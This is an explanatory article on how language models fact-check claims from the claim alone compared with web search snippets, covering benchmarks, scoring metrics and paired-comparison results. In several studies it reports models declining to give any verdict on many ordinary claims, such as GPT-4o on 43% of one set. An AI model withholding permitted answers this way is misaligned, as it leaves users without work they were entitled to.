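# Fact-checking with language models: web search snippets compared with the claim alone

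## The task, its two kinds of input and how results are scored

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a factual statement is true. Journalists at fact-checking organisations do this by hand, and a professional may need several hours or days to check one claim, according to *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023). Researchers have worked on automating the task since the early 2010s. Many recent systems rely on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given prompt. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) reviews 199 papers on such systems and sorts the work into four tasks: spotting claims worth checking, finding earlier fact-checks of the same claim, retrieving evidence, and giving a verdict.

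In a claim-only judgement, a model reaches its verdict using only the text of the claim and its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. A retrieval-augmented judgement starts with a search, and the text found is added to the model's input alongside the claim. Published comparisons disagree about whether the search helps. Differences in label sets and scoring rules can cause some of that disagreement, even when the models and search engines are the same.

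### Claims, labels and reference verdicts

Every test needs a claim, a list of labels the model may choose from, and a reference verdict that counts as correct. The simplest labels are true and false. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a large collection of claims checked against Wikipedia, uses a common three-label alternative. Its annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information, and recorded the sentences that decided the label (the gold evidence).

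Annotators had to ignore their own knowledge and choose the third label, "not enough information", when Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted a claim. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer was not enough to refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships, so the guidance was to choose the third label. A model given only the claim can't check what Wikipedia contains, so it can lose a point for correctly labelling a claim true or false when Wikipedia lacks the evidence.

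*Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) defines the six ratings used by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. A True statement is accurate with nothing significant missing, and a Mostly True statement is accurate but needs clarification. A Half True statement is partly accurate but omits important details or context. A Mostly False statement contains some truth but ignores critical facts. PolitiFact formerly called this rating "Barely True", and older datasets still use that name. A False statement is inaccurate, and a Pants on Fire statement is both inaccurate and ridiculous. A panel of at least three editors sets the rating, using the information available when the speaker made the statement.

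The choice between neighbouring ratings is a matter of editorial judgement, so researchers often merge them. Quelle and Bovet scored their models on the exact rating and also on a simple true or false split, with Half True counted as true. If all six ratings are equally common, random guessing gets one claim in six right on the exact rating and one in two on the split.

Five claim collections come up again and again:

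- PolitiFact's archive is a source from which researchers draw their own samples; Quelle and Bovet took 500 claims per rating from 21,152 fact-checks published between 2007 and 2022.
- LIAR, from Wang's *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017), is a fixed set of 12,836 PolitiFact statements with the six ratings in roughly equal numbers, apart from a smaller Pants on Fire group.
- FEVER holds 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by extracting facts from Wikipedia sentences and often altering them, with its three labels in equal shares in the test set.
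- MultiFC, which Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues (2019) built, has 34,918 claims from 26 English-language fact-checking sites, each site keeping its own 2 to 27 labels, together with up to ten saved Google results per claim.
- AVeriTeC, the work of Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, web evidence meant to predate each claim, and a fourth label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking.

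Human annotators assign the reference verdicts, and they sometimes disagree. When a second set of annotators relabelled 100 AVeriTeC claims, their agreement with the first set was 0.619, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's verdict can therefore differ from the reference and still be correct.

### From query to verdict

In one example from Quelle and Bovet's experiment, the model checked a claim from a viral image of March 2020 that Bernie Sanders "only had 3,444 votes" in Nevada. The prompt included the claim, its source and date, an instruction to use Google, and the permitted answers, which were the six PolitiFact ratings plus "uncertain". The model wrote the search query "Bernie Sanders Nevada 2020 votes count". Google returned ten ranked results, each with a title, a link and a snippet, which is a short extract from the page. The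 *Washington Post* snippet listed 6,788 votes for Sanders, and the model answered "false", citing the newspaper.

The useful search result ranked fifth. Several results above it were only headlines about the Nevada caucuses, and one below it was about Iowa. If the system had kept only the top three results, the model would have had no vote count to compare with the claim.

Studies differ at each step. Augenstein and colleagues sent the claim to Google word for word, while Quelle and Bovet let the model write the query. A claim's wording can be a poor guide to the evidence that refutes it. In an example from Thorne and colleagues, "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" is refuted by a sentence that describes Kauai as a Hawaiian island and does not mention Fiji. The search may cover the open web or a closed collection such as Wikipedia. Researchers may filter the results; Quelle and Bovet removed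 those from every fact-checking site in their dataset so that the model could not find the published answer. Researchers also choose whether to give the model snippets, selected sentences or whole pages. Some systems search repeatedly. Quelle and Bovet's could issue a new query after reading the first results, and stopped after three rounds.

In the claim-only condition of the same experiment, the model received the statement, the speaker and the date, and could not look anything up. The name "claim-only" is slightly loose because the speaker's name can itself be a clue, but both conditions include the same clues, which is what matters for the comparison. In 2019, Augenstein and colleagues, who used small networks trained on labelled claims, described a claim-only model as guessing from surface patterns in the wording. A large language model may have learned the facts, or it may have seen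 the fact-check itself in training, and a correct verdict is not enough to tell which.

### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the model's verdict matches the reference. Each label has its own precision and recall. For the label "true", precision is the share of the model's "true" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of claims whose reference label is "true" that the model also calls true. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

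An invented example shows how much these can differ. The same model judges 100 claims, of which 80 are false and 20 are true, once from the claim alone and once with web search snippets.

| | Claim-only | With snippets |
|---|---|---|
| False claims judged correctly (of 80) | 60 | 74 |
| True claims judged correctly (of 20) | 14 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 79% |
| Label "false": precision, recall, F1 | 0.91, 0.75, 0.82 | 0.83, 0.93, 0.88 |
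| Label "true": precision, recall, F1 | 0.41, 0.70, 0.52 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.32 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

In the claim-only column, for example, the model labels 34 claims "true", of which 14 are true and 20 are not. Precision for this label is 14/34, recall is 14/20 because there are 20 true claims in total, and F1 is 0.52. With snippets, the model labels only 11 claims "true" and misses three quarters of the true claims.

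Accuracy rises by five percentage points while macro-F1 falls by 0.07. The snippets have made the model more likely to answer "false", which raises accuracy when four claims in five are false. A program that answered "false" to everything would reach 80% accuracy, higher than in either column, with a macro-F1 of 0.44. Real collections are normally unbalanced too, because journalists tend to check dubious claims. In AVeriTeC's test set, 62% of the claims are refuted. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of fact-checking with language models, warn that standard metrics can mislead when labels are unbalanced.

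*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that the plain average of the recalls for each label equals the accuracy the same model would have if every label were equally common. In the example, that average is 72.5% for the claim alone and about 59% with snippets. Two careful studies could therefore observe identical behaviour from a model and report different effects of adding snippets, with accuracy rising by 5 points on a collection of mostly false claims and falling by nearly 14 on a balanced one.

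The term "F1" is also ambiguous on its own. Micro-F1 equals accuracy in tasks where each claim gets exactly one label. Weighted F1 averages the per-label F1 scores in proportion to each label's frequency, and it hardly changes in the example (0.761 to 0.765). Macro-F1 has two definitions. It can be the mean of the per-label F1 scores, or the harmonic mean of precision and recall, each averaged over the labels, which would give 0.69 and 0.61 in the example. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) showed that the two formulas can rank the same systems differently.

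FEVER and AVeriTeC also have stricter scores that credit a verdict only if the system has found adequate evidence for it, although FEVER does not require evidence for a verdict of "not enough information". A claim-only judgement comes with no evidence, so comparing the two inputs requires scores based on the verdict alone.

### What a retrieval gain consists of

Adding search results to the prompt can turn a wrong verdict into a right one, and it can do the reverse. Call the claim-only accuracy a. The fix rate r is the share of wrong claim-only verdicts that retrieval corrects, and the break rate b is the share of right ones that it overturns. Then

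change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ab

Suppose retrieval corrects a fraction r = 40% of a model's errors and makes a fraction b = 10% of its correct verdicts wrong. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 40 × 0.4 = 16 points and loses 60 × 0.1 = 6, for a net gain of 10. A model that starts at 85% has fewer errors to fix and more correct verdicts to lose, so with search results of the same quality it gains 6 points, loses 8.5, and ends 2.5 points lower. Retrieval makes no net difference when the starting accuracy is r/(r + b), which is 80% here.

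In practice, r and b will vary from model to model. The claims that a strong model gets wrong are likely to be the hard ones, for which good evidence may be scarce, and a strong model may also be better at ignoring a bad snippet. The formula can't be used to predict a model's results until someone has measured r and b for that model.

Measuring the fix rate and the break rate requires comparing the two verdicts on each claim, because the same pair of accuracy figures can result from different numbers of fixes and breaks. In the invented example, accuracy rises from 74% to 79%. The counts in the table are compatible with 14 fixes and 9 breaks, but also with 25 fixes and 20 breaks. The fix rate could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 96%, and the break rate anywhere from 12% to 27%.

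The comparison therefore has to be paired, with the same model judging the same claims under the same prompt and only the search results added. Changing the model changes *a*, and changing the claims also changes their difficulty and label shares. Prompts are harder to hold constant than they look. In Quelle and Bovet's search condition, the model also reasoned between queries, so those extra steps could partly explain any difference from the claim-only condition. Allowing the answer "uncertain" causes a similar problem if researchers drop those answers before scoring, because the two conditions then no longer cover the same claims.

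Pairing usually makes the estimate more precise as well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing differences question by question when comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to one model with two inputs. With 14 fixes and 9 breaks, the standard error of the 5-point gain is about 4.8 points. It would be about 6.0 if the two accuracies came from separate sets of 100 claims. The usual check is McNemar's test, which *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) applies to pairs of models. The test ignores claims on which both verdicts were right or both were wrong, and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. A split of 14 to 9 gives a p-value of about 0.4, so a gain of five points on 100 claims could easily be luck.

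A language model's answers also vary from run to run because they are normally sampled at random. According to *evalci* (2026), two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Some apparent fixes and breaks would therefore occur even without search. A second claim-only run on the same claims shows how many. The null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly compares two samples from one unchanged model.

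## What a model can judge from the claim alone

How much a search can add depends on how good the claim-only verdicts already are. A correct claim-only verdict can have four sources:

- Parametric knowledge of the facts: a model that has learned the minimum age for US senators can reject a claim about a 22-year-old senator.
- Memory of a published fact-check: the training data contained the fact-checker's article, and the model reproduces its conclusion.
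- Wording: the claim resembles false claims in the training data, for instance because it follows the pattern of a known conspiracy theory.
- A default lean towards one label: the model answers "false" when it has nothing to go on, which is usually right in a collection of mostly false claims.

Memory of a fact-check has little practical value, because a claim that someone has already checked needs no new verdict. Relying on a claim's wording or leaning toward one label by default can stop working on a different set of claims. Overall accuracy doesn't show which of the four sources produced the correct verdicts. To separate them, researchers test models on claims newer than the training data, rewrite claims without changing their meaning, or score each label separately.

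### Claims newer than the training data

A model can't have memorised a fact-check published after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that adds 1,000 claims from professional fact-checkers every quarter. Half are acceptable as presented ("true" here) and half are false or misleading ("false"). Models rate each claim from −1 for false to 1 for true, and the main score is the mean squared error (MSE). Rating a false claim 1 or a true claim −1 gives a squared error of 4 for that claim, while answering 0 every time gives an MSE of about 1. Without search, the average MSE rose from roughly 0.6 before the models' cutoffs to above 0.8 after them. Many of the claims come with images or videos, but the error also rose on claims without any.

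Some of the earlier performance therefore came from the training data, although we can't tell from the rise whether the models had learned the facts or the fact-checks, since the training data stops including both at the same date. Even a recent claim may not be new to the model. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, had six models write a fact-checking article about each of 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025 without looking anything up. They then compared the evidence in these articles with that in the human fact-checkers' articles. For 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model, the evidence was similar enough to count as a match on all three similarity measures. One claim was that Barron Trump had announced a Senate run for 2028. The models could refute it by combining his birth year, 2006, with the minimum age of 30 for senators.

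These shares are rough, since the two measures based on meaning agreed with human judges on only 76% and 82% of a sample. Qwen 3.5, the model with the highest share, also has no published training cutoff. Even a model with a recent cutoff may not recall what it has seen, as *HALLMARK* (2026) found for models that checked academic citations from memory.

Tests of older models found no sudden drop in accuracy on claims from after the training cutoff. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, gave five models 61,514 claims in 30 languages, without search. GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.6% on claims from before its cutoff and 80.5% on later ones, and GPT-3.5's was 66.1% and 79.8%. Quelle and Bovet also saw no sudden drop at the cutoff for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both teams suggest that later rounds of training may have added newer facts.

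A change in the label mix could produce the same pattern. In *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023), 54% of the PolitiFact items dated after the model's cutoff were rated False and another 18% Pants on Fire, a very different mix from the earlier items. A model that tends to answer "false" becomes more accurate on such claims without having learned anything. Refusals also complicate the comparison. In the study by Saju and colleagues, GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, and its accuracy is calculated only on the rest. It judged about 42% of all the claims correctly. VeriTaS is the better test of the cutoff's effect because its two labels are equally common in every quarter.

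### Wording and the lean towards "false"

If a model's verdict changes when only the claim's wording changes, the verdict depended at least partly on the wording. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) calls the share of verdicts that change this way the flip rate. Its annotators accept a rewrite only if no possible evidence could support one version of the claim and not the other. The models in that study also saw an image containing evidence, so its flip rates don't measure judgement from the claim alone, but the same test would work on models given only the claim.

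Existing evidence on wording is less direct. All five models tested by Saju and colleagues were more accurate on claims phrased as opinions than on claims stated as facts (78.8% against 64.8% for GPT-4o). Saju and colleagues suspect that the models rely on tone and plausibility. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to name the basis of its verdict on 800 AI-written false claims about events after its cutoff. It reported no reliable basis for 398 verdicts and general knowledge for 370, such as knowing that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips. It attributed 31 to a familiar conspiracy pattern and one to a specific remembered fact. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but the answers suggest that general knowledge can help a model judge many claims even when the event is new.

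Scoring the labels separately shows that the models favor one label by default. The table gives the VeriTaS results for models without search in the first quarter of 2026, when all the claims were newer than the models' training data.

| Model | Accuracy | MSE, all claims | MSE, true claims | MSE, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 0.453 | 0.572 | 0.337 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 0.632 | 1.097 | 0.167 |
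| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 0.636 | 1.210 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 77.2% | 0.675 | 1.059 | 0.290 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 0.701 | 1.179 | 0.240 |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 0.826 | 1.418 | 0.247 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 69.8% | 0.887 | 1.404 | 0.373 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% | 0.943 | 1.270 | 0.635 |

Every model made larger errors on true claims than on false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was equivalent to rating about 30 in 100 true claims as completely false, and about one in 100 false claims as completely true. An accuracy of 81% on new claims is impressive, but much of it comes from a tendency to answer "false".

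The models also rank differently on accuracy and MSE. Accuracy is based on sorting the ratings into false, uncertain and true, and almost no claim has "uncertain" as its reference label, so a cautious rating nearly always counts as wrong. MSE penalizes cautious ratings much less. This probably explains why Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest MSE but only the fifth-highest accuracy, and why GPT-5.2's accuracy is below 50%.

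Several of these models already have successors. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, without search on open questions about facts that had changed after 16 February 2026. The model answered 24 of 103 correctly. Lucky guesses are much less likely on open questions than on true-or-false ones, so this score is closer to a measure of what the model can work out about recent changes.

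### Nine datasets with and without search

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini, on nine datasets, with and without web search snippets. The claim-only prompt contained ten worked examples and asked for a brief explanation followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE". In the search condition, the models also received the top five Google snippets.

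The main score is ROC-AUC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When a method gives only true or false verdicts, ROC-AUC is the average of its recall on true claims and its recall on false claims, so favoring one label does not in itself raise the score. The study also reports PR-AUC, which depends on how common false claims are. On the PopQA dataset, one method had a PR-AUC of 75.1 even though its ROC-AUC was 49.7, no better than chance.

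The table shows ROC-AUC without and then with snippets. The last column is GPT-4.1, a much larger model, without search.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 | Ministral | Phi-4-mini | GPT-4.1, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Fact: fact-checkers' claims in 25 languages | 51.9 → 73.3 | 57 → 73 | 51 → 73 | 62.8 |
| AVeriTeC: supported or refuted claims only | 62.9 → 74.4 | 63 → 77 | 53 → 72 | 76.7 |
| PopQA: Llama's short answers, many on obscure subjects | 72.8 → 72.8 | 64 → 76 | 63 → 78 | 84.7 |
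| UHead: statements from Mistral's long answers | 72.8 → 72.7 | 67 → 75 | 60 → 71 | 87.0 |
| Wild Hallucinations: statements from Llama's long answers | 73.8 → 71.0 | 64 → 70 | 65 → 66 | 81.8 |
| Common Claims: statements written by GPT-3 | 74.3 → 73.3 | 72 → 73 | 72 → 73 | 80.3 |
| CounterFact: template sentences | 75.4 → 74.3 | 75 → 75 | 75 → 74 | 90.8 |
| Companies: template sentences | 89.5 → 89.0 | 88 → 87 | 88 → 87 | 92.3 |
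| Cities: template sentences | 98.6 → 98.4 | 98 → 98 | 96 → 95 | 99.5 |

(The study's ROC-AUC results for Ministral repeat GPT-4.1's PR-AUC figures by mistake. The last column uses the figures printed with the other two models.)

Snippets helped most on X-Fact and AVeriTeC, the two collections of real fact-checked claims, by 11 to 22 points. Fact-checkers have published verdicts on these claims, however, so a search may simply return the answer. On X-Fact, the models also refused to judge up to 58% of non-English claims, and some of the improvement may come from snippets getting them to answer at all. AVeriTeC has only 349 claims, so its gain is less certain.

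On PopQA, search snippets improved Ministral's score by 12 points and Phi-4-mini's by 15 but did not improve Llama's. The claims came from Llama's own answers. It isn't clear why the effect differed between models.

Search snippets did not help on the template sentences. The models were already almost perfect on Cities, which has claims such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". On CounterFact, all three small models scored near 75 with or without snippets, while GPT-4.1 reached 90.8 from memory. The small models had room to improve, so either the snippets lacked the deciding fact or the models failed to use it.

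Averaged over the nine datasets, GPT-4.1 scored 84.0 without search, relying on its parametric knowledge. Llama (77.7), Ministral (78.2) and Phi-4-mini (76.5) scored lower even with five search snippets. X-Fact was the only dataset where all three smaller models beat GPT-4.1.

The study also tested methods that skip the written verdict and use signals from inside the model as it processes the claim. The authors' own method, INTRA, uses the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or part of a word). For each middle layer *l*, a learned weighted average turns the activations into one vector h_l. A linear classifier then gives a probability that the claim is true, and a regression combines the layers:

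p_l = σ(Wᵀh_l)

score = Σ β_l q(p_l) + b

Here σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, q puts the layers on a common scale, and W, β_l and b are learned from labelled claims.

With Llama, INTRA and search snippets both averaged 77.7. But the tie depends on PopQA, the dataset that supplied INTRA's training claims. Without PopQA, INTRA averages 76.2 and snippets 78.3. Snippets also scored higher with the other two models, by 5.4 points for Ministral and 7.0 for Phi-4-mini. INTRA was much faster, though, taking 56 milliseconds per claim with Ministral, compared with 950 for the search condition.

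### Classifiers trained on labelled claims

Before large language models, most claim-only systems were small text classifiers trained on thousands of labelled examples. These classifiers can still beat a prompted model on a benchmark. *Explore the Potential of LLMs in Misinformation Detection* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared two trained networks, BERT and EANN, with five prompted models, including GPT-3.5. On LTCR, a collection of Chinese rumours from the COVID-19 pandemic, EANN had a macro-F1 of 94.2, compared with 85.8 for the best prompted model. On FakeNewsNet, a collection of political and entertainment news, the figures were 75.5 and 63.0.

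Results on the third dataset, FND23, a set of English headlines, show that high accuracy can mean little. EANN had the highest accuracy, 89.2%, with a macro-F1 of 47.3. The prompted model Vicuna had an accuracy of 89.1% and a macro-F1 of 47.1. A program that gave every item the same label and was right on 89% of them would also have a macro-F1 of 47.1, so both models were behaving almost exactly like such a program. Mistral, another prompted model, had the best macro-F1, 61.7, but an accuracy of only 80.6%.

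A trained classifier has advantages that don't require knowing whether a claim is true. It learns how common each label is and where the fact-checkers draw the line between neighbouring ratings. It can also learn the claim writers' habits. If FEVER's annotators often made a false claim by adding "not" to a true sentence, that word alone would predict the label. According to *Get Your Vitamin C!* (2021), a claim-only classifier had reached 61.7% accuracy on FEVER, where guessing gets about a third right. The system that Thorne and colleagues released with the dataset retrieved evidence but scored 50.9% when only its verdicts were graded.

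Some test claims are also near-copies of training claims. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) examined 50 LIAR claims that RoBERTa, a trained classifier, got right and GPT-4 got wrong. Several were almost identical to claims in the training data, so RoBERTa could have got them right by memorising the labels.

These advantages hold only when new claims resemble the training set. *Get Your Vitamin C!* deliberately removed them by pairing each claim with two pieces of evidence, one that supports it and one that either refutes it or doesn't settle it. The claim's wording therefore doesn't help predict the label, and a claim-only classifier trained on the real examples scored 50%, the same as always answering "supported".

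INTRA shows a similar limit with a classifier that can draw on a language model's knowledge. The Llama version beat GPT-4.1 on PopQA (89.3 to 84.7), where it had trained on similar claims, but lost on seven of the other eight datasets, including AVeriTeC (66.7 to 76.7).

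## Live web search compared with the claim alone

Vazhentsev and colleagues gave every model the top five Google snippets for each claim. A fact-checking system can also let the model write its own queries and decide how often to search. *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared six models with and without this kind of search. The models are now old, but few later studies examine the search process as closely.

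### A model that writes its own queries

The main model in this system has no internet access. Its prompt includes instructions for requesting a search by writing "SEARCH:" followed by a query. The program sends that query, without the original claim, to a second language model, made by the company Cohere, which searches the web and returns a written summary. The main model then continues its analysis and can search again before answering "true" or "false". The models averaged between one and two searches per claim.

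In one example, the claim was that oil and gas prices in June 2008 and March 2022 showed price gouging by oil companies. The model searched for the oil price in each month and found about $132 to $140 a barrel for June 2008 and about $100 to $116 for March 2022. It answered "false", reasoning that high prices alone don't prove gouging because geopolitical events had pushed them up in both years. The verdict therefore depended on how the model understood "price gouging".

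The main test used 588 claims from LIAR-New, a collection of statements that PolitiFact checked from October 2021 onwards. Tian and colleagues counted Half True and above as true, so 84% of the claims counted as false. To save money, they tested the older GPT-4 on only 100 of the claims. The table shows the average macro-F1 over five runs, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Claim-only | With search | Change |
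|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 58.4 ± 6.4 | 57.5 ± 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52.9 ± 7.6 | 58.6 ± 7.6 | +5.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.3 ± 5.8 | 64.7 ± 5.3 | +5.4 |
| GPT-4-0613 (100 claims) | 47.8 ± 9.2 | 68.3 ± 14.5 | +20.5 |
| GPT-4-0125 | 58.9 ± 7.7 | 71.7 ± 4.5 | +12.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.1 ± 3.6 | 71.3 ± 6.6 | +7.2 |

GPT-4-0125 is the only model whose intervals with search and with the claim alone don't overlap. GPT-4-0613 has the largest gain, but its interval with search is wide, from 54 to 83.

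The gains look much smaller when measured by accuracy. Tian and colleagues also report an F1 score for each label, and those scores imply the following counts of correct verdicts for the three OpenAI models.

| Model | True claims judged correctly | False claims judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17 → 33 of 93 | 482 → 474 of 495 | 84.9% → 86.2% |
| GPT-4-0125 | 14 → 40 of 93 | 485 → 474 of 495 | 84.9% → 87.4% |
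| GPT-4-0613 | 0 → 7 of 11 | 87 → 81 of 89 | 87% → 88% |

Without search, all three models called almost every claim false. Search helped them recognise more of the true claims but also led to some extra errors on false ones. GPT-4-0125's accuracy rose by less than three points, but with equal numbers of true and false claims, the same behaviour would have raised it from 57% to 69%. GPT-4-0613 got only one more verdict right per 100 claims, and its 20-point rise in macro-F1 depends on 11 true claims.

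The system could also read PolitiFact, the source of the reference verdicts, and used it more than any other site. Tian and colleagues tested blocking it in a version that searched with DuckDuckGo and had GPT-3.5 summarise the top ten results. GPT-4-0125's score fell from 70.3 to 66.9, still eight points above its claim-only score. GPT-3.5 scored 60.3 with or without PolitiFact, only one point above its claim-only score.

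### Where search changed nothing or did harm

Some LIAR-New statements are hard to judge because they leave out context. Earlier work had sorted these by what was missing, and Tian and colleagues compared four models' scores with and without search in each group. Search helped all four models when written evidence was missing. It also brought some improvement when a date was missing, or when a photo, video or recording was.

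Web search gave mixed results on statements that didn't identify the speaker or the location, and some models' scores fell sharply. Tian and colleagues suspect that the search found the wrong context. Most LIAR-New claims concern the United States, and a model working from the claim alone may assume that each one does. If the claim were "The governor cut school funding", for example, a search could return an article about a governor in another country, and the model might then drop its correct assumption. With GPT-4-0125, searching with DuckDuckGo gave much worse results than searching with Cohere when the location or date was missing. Search made no difference on statements that already contained enough context.

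Search also made almost no difference to GPT-4-0125 on four other datasets:

- FEVER: 93.3 to 93.7
- FEVER-v2, a harder version of FEVER: 84.7 to 84.6
- FaVIQ, whose claims come from questions people asked: 77.7 to 78.0
- X-Fact: 56.8 to 57.3

GPT-3.5 lost 4.9 points on FEVER-v2 with search. Tian and colleagues suggest that many of these claims were too easy for search to help, either because the training data covered them or because the facts were simple. That is plausible for FEVER, but GPT-4-0125 was far from perfect on X-Fact, where it averaged less than half a search per claim and so judged many claims from memory. Vazhentsev and colleagues supplied snippets for every X-Fact claim, and their small models improved greatly. The amount of searching may explain part of this difference, although the models and metrics also differ.

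Searching Wikipedia instead of the open web gave worse results than not searching at all. Tian and colleagues built a local index of English Wikipedia and let GPT-3.5 query it in the same way as the web. The model's macro-F1 on LIAR-New was between 49 and 50, compared with 59.3 from the claim alone. A program that always answered "false" would score about 46. Wikipedia may contain the background to a political statement, but it is less likely than news coverage to contain the detail that decides the verdict.

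### The effect of ratings and refusals on the score

The effect of search varies with PolitiFact's rating in Quelle and Bovet's results. The table gives the share of claims that each model correctly classified as true or false, without search and with Google results.

| PolitiFact rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 49.1% → 67.6% | 71.3% → 84.9% |
| Mostly True | 42.4% → 67.3% | 79.3% → 80.9% |
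| Half True | 36.2% → 51.6% | 51.9% → 67.3% |
| Mostly False | 79.6% → 71.1% | 68.7% → 55.8% |
| False | 81.6% → 88.8% | 88.1% → 86.1% |
| Pants on Fire | 92.2% → 93.4% | 91.8% → 93.9% |
| Average of the six | 63.5% → 73.3% | 75.2% → 78.2% |

As in the LIAR-New test, most of the improvement was on true claims. Both models became worse at judging Mostly False claims, and GPT-4 lost 13 points on them. Evidence for the accurate part of a misleading claim can change the verdict from false to true. For example, Donald Trump said that the Obama administration gave Iran "$400 million in ransom payment cash". The search results confirmed the cash payment and showed a dispute over whether it was a ransom. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False, but the model answered "half true", which counts as true when the ratings are grouped into true and false.

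Search helped GPT-4 tell broadly true claims from broadly false ones but made it worse at matching PolitiFact's exact rating. Its average accuracy on the six ratings fell from 36.7% to 34.4% with search, while GPT-3.5's rose from 24.7% to 27.9%. *Large language models require curated context for reliable political fact-checking* likewise reports only poor to moderate accuracy from ordinary web search, in a test of 15 models on the six ratings.

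Search can also change how often a model gives a verdict. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o write 47 news stories from prompts with deliberate mistakes, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They extracted 697 checkable claims by hand and asked GPT-4o to judge each one, first from the claim alone and then with up to five Google snippets. The correct verdicts in the table include a few with faulty reasoning.

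| GPT-4o's answer | 165 true claims | 532 false claims | All 697 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 143 → 112 | 206 → 381 | 349 → 493 |
| Wrong | 4 → 24 | 29 → 68 | 33 → 92 |
| No verdict | 18 → 29 | 297 → 83 | 315 → 112 |

Adding web search snippets to the claim raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 50% to 71% when a missing verdict counts as a failure, but lowered it from 91% to 84% when only the claims it judged are counted. A fact-checker who wants as many claims as possible sorted would therefore prefer the snippets, while one who intends to publish the verdicts without checking them would prefer to leave them out.

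The snippets helped only with false claims. On true claims they overturned at least 31 of GPT-4o's 143 correct verdicts, or 22%. The pattern was the opposite on PolitiFact claims, probably because the models' verdicts without snippets were different. From the claim alone, GPT-4o had recognised 87% of the true claims in the news stories and declined to judge more than half of the false ones.

Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing. One claim correctly stated that the pianist Bruce Liu had played Chopin's first piano concerto in a competition final, but GPT-4o rejected it after seeing a snippet that mentioned Liu and the second concerto.

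Google returned no results for 114 claims. The prompt for these claims still contained the phrase "the related search snippets", followed by an empty list. GPT-4o judged 74 of them anyway, 64 correctly. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model treated the empty list as evidence that the claim was false. Since about three quarters of the claims were false, that guess would usually have been right. It would work poorly for local news, where a true event may have received little online coverage.

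The claim-only prompt also asked for the shortest possible answer, while the prompt with snippets asked for a reasoned explanation. This difference may account for some of the drop in missing verdicts.

### Search with newer models

The largest paired comparison from 2026 shows much bigger gains. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) drew its claims from Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write under misleading posts on X. A note becomes public only after contributors with differing viewpoints rate it helpful. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to turn the posts and notes into standalone claims in five languages, all about politics or finance. They tested the models on the 3,578 most recent claims, from 2025. The labels came from the notes and matched the researchers' own fact-checks in 90.3% of the examples they audited.

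The table gives macro-F1 for the three models that could search the web. "Thinking" means the model reasoned at length before answering but had no search results.

| Model | Claim-only | Claim-only with thinking | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

Every model with search scored higher than every model without it, including seven other models that Singh and colleagues tested on the claim alone. Answering "false" more often can't explain the higher scores, because 63% of the test claims are true.

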